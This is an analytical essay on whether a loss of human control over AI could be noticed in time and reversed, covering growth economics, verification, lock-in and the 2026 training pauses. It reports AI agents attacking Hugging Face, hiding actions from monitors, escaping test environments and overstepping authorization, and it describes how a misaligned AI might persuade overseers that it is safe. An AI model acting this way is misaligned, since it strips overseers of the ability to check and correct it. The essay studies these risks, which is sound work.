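Bowkis and colleagues at AISI think that handing alignment research to agents could go badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. Researchers can judge an advanced system's safety only from indirect evidence. Training rewards agents for research that looks right to human reviewers, so the remaining errors are likely to be ones reviewers miss. And if copies of one model produce most of the evidence, the pieces may share the same flaw.

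Suppose a dangerous system has a 20% chance of passing each of five safety tests. If the tests fail independently, it passes all five with probability 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If they all have the same blind spot, the probability is still 20%. A developer who wrongly assumed the tests were independent would feel almost certain that a system that passed all five was safe, and might discover the mistake only after deploying it.

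## Whether a loss of control could be noticed in time and undone

Suppose a government needs five years to notice a problem, argue about it and pass a law. By the time the law takes effect, an economy growing by 2% a year is 10% larger, while one growing by 30% a year is 3.7 times as large, and the law may deal with companies that no longer matter. British output per worker grew by 64% between 1770 and 1860, and an economy growing by 30% a year would expand by the same percentage in less than two years.

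In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Fast growth would leave people less time to notice that they were losing control. It wouldn't by itself stop them from taking control back later, so the premises about speed and permanence need separate evidence.

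### Whether growth could become explosive

Investors can double the number of machines in a few years, but not the number of workers. As machines multiply, there are fewer workers for each one, so each new machine adds less to output. If AI does the work, this limit disappears, because a company can buy more workers just as it buys more machines.

Suppose that each year machines produce output worth a third of their own value, the economy reinvests a quarter of its output, and 5% of the machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by about 3% a year (0.25 × 0.33 − 0.05). If machines run by AI produced 1.4 times their own value each year, the stock would grow by 30% a year (0.25 × 1.4 − 0.05). Output would grow at the same rate as long as the machines needed no people. If some of the machines also did research that made the others more productive, growth would keep speeding up.

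A common threshold for explosive growth is 30% a year. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) report in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that standard growth models can produce growth this fast when AI automates most tasks, including finding new ideas.

A second argument is based on history. Economic growth has sped up enormously over the past ten thousand years, and David Roodman built a statistical model of that pattern. In the model's median projection, world output becomes infinite in 2047. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo calls the model excellent but suspects that Roodman himself wouldn't use it to predict when transformative AI will arrive. Output can't become infinite, so something must break the pattern first, and the model can't be used to predict when.

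The main objection is about bottlenecks, such as Jones and Tonetti's weak links. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise American productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. He lowers this to less than 0.53% because many of the remaining tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success for AI to learn from. Other economists expect a delay like the one Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and add that what firms spend on reorganising doesn't show up as output.

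Acemoglu's figure depends on which tasks AI can do, so it's a poor guide to an economy in which AI can do nearly all of them. The weak-link argument is stronger, because a single task that still needs people can hold back everything else. But economic bottlenecks protect human control only if they also constrain whatever threatens it.

### Losing control before output rises

Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in this December 2020 essay that it might not have to. He was writing about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He expected this to be a drawn-out period rather than a single day.

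New AI abilities could both speed up economic growth and cause an irreversible loss of human control. But the abilities that speed up growth may differ from the ones that end human control, and each set has its own delay before it takes effect. Anyone who expects both outcomes at the same time therefore has to explain why the abilities would arrive together and why the delays would match.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why humans might lose control before AI speeds up the whole economy. For the economy to speed up, AI has to become cheaper than human workers, and companies have to design products, test them and build factories. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run couldn't replace many office workers, but it might be worth the price as the hidden strategist of a political movement. Wars can also move faster than markets, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

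A misaligned system might only have to persuade the people in charge that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid. Its position would then improve with time, and it might not need to conquer anything. In other scenarios, no AI system has aims of its own. A company that dismisses the risk could use its AI tools to win the public argument, or persuasive AI could damage public debate so badly that people no longer agreed on what the problem was. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI secret, so the balance of power could shift with little change in economic output.

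Kokotajlo also argues that humans could lose control before a slow takeoff begins, so the years of slower growth might not serve as a warning. Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. That means output grows by about 19% a year for four years before it grows by 100% in a single year. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that is as capable as a human but costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to neutralise its opponents, perhaps by convincing the government that certain restrictions are enough to make it safe. The AI then needs time to overcome those restrictions, so growth is slow enough to meet Christiano's definition even though humans have already lost control.

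Kokotajlo's precedent is European empire. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. Yet world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend, and growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. A reader of the essay objected that growth had already begun to accelerate by 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the leading countries is a better measure than world output, because growth would speed up there first, but he thought most of his points still held.

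Kokotajlo says that his arguments aren't conclusive, and that the point of no return could also come during the acceleration or years after it. One of his assumptions has aged badly. In 2020 he could describe the opposition to a misaligned AI as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers. By November 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both calling for limits on AI development, so such a system would have far more people to win over. (They are also people with a commercial reason to believe that their latest safeguards work.)

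His point about measurement still holds. Growth statistics record what AI has already done to the economy, which can lag far behind what it can do. Catalini and colleagues cite an estimate that AI's abilities overlap with skills worth 11.7% of American wages, while the skills for which researchers have observed adoption account for 2.2%. In another estimate they cite, about 80% of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models, but in the vast majority of cases firms need extra software or a reorganisation before they can use AI for those tasks.

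AI companies can use their own models much sooner than the wider economy can. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports a METR study, published that November, which found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. Amodei says current models can't yet build their successors without human involvement but may be able to soon. Someone watching only national output or employment could miss this change.

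People also tend to notice exponential processes late. Suppose AI systems make 1% of the important decisions in an economy and their share doubles every year, reaching half after about 5.6 years. If people become alarmed when the share reaches 10%, they have about 2.3 years left. If the share doubles only once a decade, they have about 23 years left. In both cases almost 60% of the time has passed before anyone reacts, but 23 years is long enough to pass several laws and find out which work.

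### Whether people could still check the work

People can notice a loss of control only if they can tell whether AI systems are doing what people want. Catalini and colleagues think this ability will become the scarcest input in the economy.

One economic model gives each task two costs, that of automating it and that of verifying the result. The cost of automation keeps falling as computing gets cheaper and AI learns from more data, but the cost of verification falls much more slowly because it depends on the time and experience of human experts. The "measurability gap" is the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check, and in this model it widens as computing power grows.

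This would explain why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code spread first. A person can judge a picture in seconds, but not a twenty-year plan for a city's water supply. A company could deploy an agent to write such plans long before anyone knew whether they were good. Catalini and colleagues call the area where automation is cheap and verification is unaffordable the "runaway risk zone". Firms have a reason to enter it because they keep the profits from unchecked work, while others bear much of the damage if it goes wrong.

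The number of people able to check AI's work may shrink at the same time. Most experts learned their trade by doing routine work early in their careers. If AI does that work, firms save money now but have fewer experts later, when they most need people who can spot mistakes. Existing experts also have an incentive to record what they know as training data for the AI systems that would replace them. The fall in junior hiring described earlier would be an early sign of this loss of expertise if AI caused it, but remote work may explain much of it.

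Catalini and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, having AI check AI, can produce false confidence. The checker may share the agent's blind spots, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. METR accepted some of this risk when it used AI agents to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* is a theoretical paper, and it assumes much of what would make checking hard. Some work is far easier to check than to do. For example, a computer can check a formal mathematical proof much faster than people can find one, and nobody has to trust the proof's author. The paper also describes some remedies. Better monitoring tools can reduce an agent's behaviour to signals that an expert can follow, simulated practice can train people who never had a junior job, and developers can build systems that act cautiously when oversight weakens. These remedies help less when people disagree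 about what a good result would be, as they do about many political decisions.

People can also detect common faults by checking a random sample of an agent's actions, and the sample doesn't have to grow with the agent's output. Suppose 1% of the actions are harmful and an inspector can recognise a harmful one. A random sample of 300 will include at least one harmful action about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), whether the agent took ten thousand actions or ten billion.

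Inspecting a sample of runs works much less well for rare faults. Anthropic found break-ins in six of its 141,006 test runs. An inspector would need to examine about 70,000 runs, some of which last for days, to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that rare. If a single action could do irreversible damage, finding an example in a sample afterwards would be too late.

OpenAI has chosen to automatically monitor all activity by its most capable models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity surfacing. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another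 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. That is a lot, but a company can supply it, which suggests that the resources needed for verification aren't fixed by human reading speed.

It is less certain how well the monitoring works. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in 2026 and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. OpenAI's own agents then found further weaknesses, some of which let them escape their test environments and reach the internet. In a statement quoted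 in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI said the agents found no route that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This doesn't rule out that a more capable agent could find a route that is harder to exploit.

### What could make a loss permanent

Even if people notice a loss of control too late to prevent it, they might still reverse it. Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might fix the shape of society for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he lists the claim that AI might fix society in this way among the weakest points of his case, and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

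Riedel later wrote a much fuller account with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). They argue that AI able to do everything humans can would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue the same aims for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. To follow their argument, it helps to look at what has made institutions change until now and how AI could prevent it.

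| Why institutions change | How AI could prevent it | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| People forget or reinterpret the founders' aims | Many digital copies, with automatic correction of errors, preserve the aims, and AI systems that understand them settle new cases | The founders can specify their aims, or preserve a mind that knows them |
| Leaders die and their successors want something else | AI systems don't age, and the institution can compare later versions with the originals and restore them | AI systems reliably keep to the aims they start with |
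| Officials and soldiers disobey | AI systems do the administration and policing | AI systems obey, and nobody else can stop them |
| Rivals or disasters destroy the institution | The institution spreads out its copies and equipment, and defends them | It is dominant from the start and never meets a stronger rival |

Most of these mechanisms depend on AI systems that keep the same aims through endless copying and repair. The view that alignment is extremely hard is therefore in tension with the view that lock-in is very likely. If nobody can make AI systems keep their aims, a dictator's machines may drift away from the dictator's wishes, and the successors of an AI system that seized power may drift away from its aims. Such a world could still be terrible for humans, but its instability would give people chances to intervene.

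Dominance is the other demanding condition. A company or a small country could store its constitution perfectly and still lose a war. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. They argue only that this would be possible, not that anyone will do it.

Lock-in also doesn't have to mean humans lose control. The same technology could protect a constitution that always lets people change the government and the AI systems that work for it. Humans would lose control if the rules left nobody able to revise them, even if a human ruler had devised those rules.

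Little in history resembles lock-in on this scale. Garfinkel could think of very few decisions that had lasted for even hundreds of years, and Kokotajlo's own example of a point of no return was later partly reversed. He argues that by 1700 people outside Europe could do little to stop Europeans from dominating the world, but India became independent in 1947, and most other colonies in Asia and Africa followed within a few decades. Less was reversed in the Americas, where colonization destroyed many of the peoples who might have ended foreign rule. Settlers and their descendants kept most of the land there, and many of the cultures they displaced never recovered.

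Given this record, we should doubt that anything in particular will last forever. But regimes usually fell because leaders died, armies changed sides or foreign rivals won, and AI might remove these causes. The record is good evidence against permanence as long as governments depend on human soldiers and officials, but it would be much weaker evidence about a government whose police and army were machines.

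### Systems that cost too much to switch off

People could also lose the ability to reverse course without anyone trying to make the change permanent. Once hospitals, food supply and banking run on AI, switching it off may do more harm than leaving it on. In the production example with an elasticity of 2, output rose from 1 to about 21 after the machines multiplied, so returning to the original number of machines would cut output by about 95%. People used to the larger economy would probably tolerate serious problems with the machines before agreeing to such a cut.

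People could depend on AI as completely as they do on electricity and still keep control of each AI system, provided they could replace it with a different one. Dependence becomes dangerous when replacement is difficult or impossible. If every system runs on one of a few similar models, a fault in one model will be in most of the others too, leaving no safe system to switch to. If the people who used to do the work have retired without training successors, humans can't take it over either. And if AI systems control the switching, replacing them requires their cooperation.

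The last of these conditions is starting to appear in computer security. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most security work, "including defending against other models". This is a sensible way to defend a network, but it makes any later decision to stop harder, because switching off OpenAI's most capable models would also remove much of its defence against everyone else's.

Some people might hand over control willingly. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes earlier Axios reporting that some Anthropic employees had come to expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it. Amodei disputed that reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. Under the definition used here, a voluntary transfer would still be a loss of control if people couldn't later revoke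 it. Even people who were sure the systems were wise would be deciding for later generations, who might disagree.

### What the developers stopped in 2026

AI companies' decisions in 2026 are a test of how reversible AI development is at present. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. When it announced this on 18 August, it was still holding back its largest planned training run. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had suggested a week earlier that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing down a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

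The pause was partial, since other research and work on customer products continued (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

In September another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused the training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, then resumed on 1 October after repairing the flaws its own agents had found. It told the public about the resumption on 23 October. By then it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI had been reviewing its models' past activity since July, which suggests that it discovered at least some of these cases only through that review.

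In late September, OpenAI also decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later, on 17 November. According to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it is the first public OpenAI model that the company rates "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI, and OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. Within two months of withholding one model over its behaviour, then, the company was selling another that it considered more dangerous in an important respect. That may have been reasonable if the new model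 behaves better, but the decision in September only delayed a release and didn't change the company's direction.

Anthropic later slowed down without an incident forcing it to. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said the aim was to meet "a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). UNN adds that Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, had recently suspended public releases of new frontier models, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

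Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. He had recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the shorter period to competition and to investors who want new models quickly. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its initial public offering less than two weeks earlier.

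These episodes are evidence that humans can still stop training an AI model. Staff interrupted training within days of deciding to, fixed the problems they had found and started again, and no report describes a model resisting the decision. This is evidence against the claim that people have already permanently lost control of AI development.

These were easy cases, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic paused systems that were mostly still inside the laboratory, so no hospital or bank lost a service it depended on. Each company also decided for itself, and nothing obliged its rivals to wait. Amodei wants the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. He rejects a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, although he says Anthropic would stop if it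 concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed limits, which could rise over time, on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. As of the end of November, both the law and the limits were only proposals.

Even if stopping for 11 days counts as a success, it would be harder to stop for years, across every leading company, after most of the economy has come to rely on the product. Nobody has tried anything like that. The pressure that cut Anthropic's waiting period from 60 days to 14 would presumably be far stronger then.

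### Slow losses and quick recoveries

The speed of a transformation does not determine whether it can be reversed. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading helped to wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars in share value within minutes, and prices mostly recovered within the hour. Exchanges cancelled many of the strangest trades and later improved their circuit breakers. The crash happened much too fast for anyone to prevent it, but the exchanges, the regulators and the records of who owned what were all intact afterwards.

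A language can disappear over three or four generations, slowly enough for everyone to notice. Parents stop speaking it to their children because another language is more useful for work, and no single family does anything drastic. After the last fluent speaker dies, linguists may have recordings and a grammar, but nobody is left who could correct their mistakes. A community can bring a language back into everyday use, as happened with Hebrew, but that revival took enormous effort, and Jewish communities had kept reading and writing Hebrew throughout.

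Human control of AI could also be lost gradually. Suppose that over forty years AI takes over accounting, then auditing, then the drafting of financial law. Each step saves money and works well, and economic growth never exceeds 3% a year. By the end, no living person has ever audited a large company, and only other AI systems have the expertise to tell whether the AI auditors are honest. People would have had decades to object, but each year objecting would have been a little more expensive and the need for it a little less obvious.

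A sudden failure in the first of those decades would be easier to undo. If an AI auditor went badly wrong while thousands of human auditors were still working, companies could switch it off and hire humans again within weeks. The failure might also persuade governments to keep enough people in training. Kokotajlo counts such "warning shots" among the most important features of how AI arrives, because people can learn from a small disaster only if it comes before a large one. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been such a warning for OpenAI, which now isolates and monitors its agents much more strictly than it did in July.

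How much control people can recover depends on what they still have when they decide to act: staff who understand the work, courts and security forces that answer to them, other systems to switch to, and a physical way to turn machines off. A fast change threatens control by leaving no time to use these things, while a slow one can let them decay even though people have time to notice. A government that wants to preserve them therefore has to pay for human auditors and manual controls during years when they look like a waste of money.
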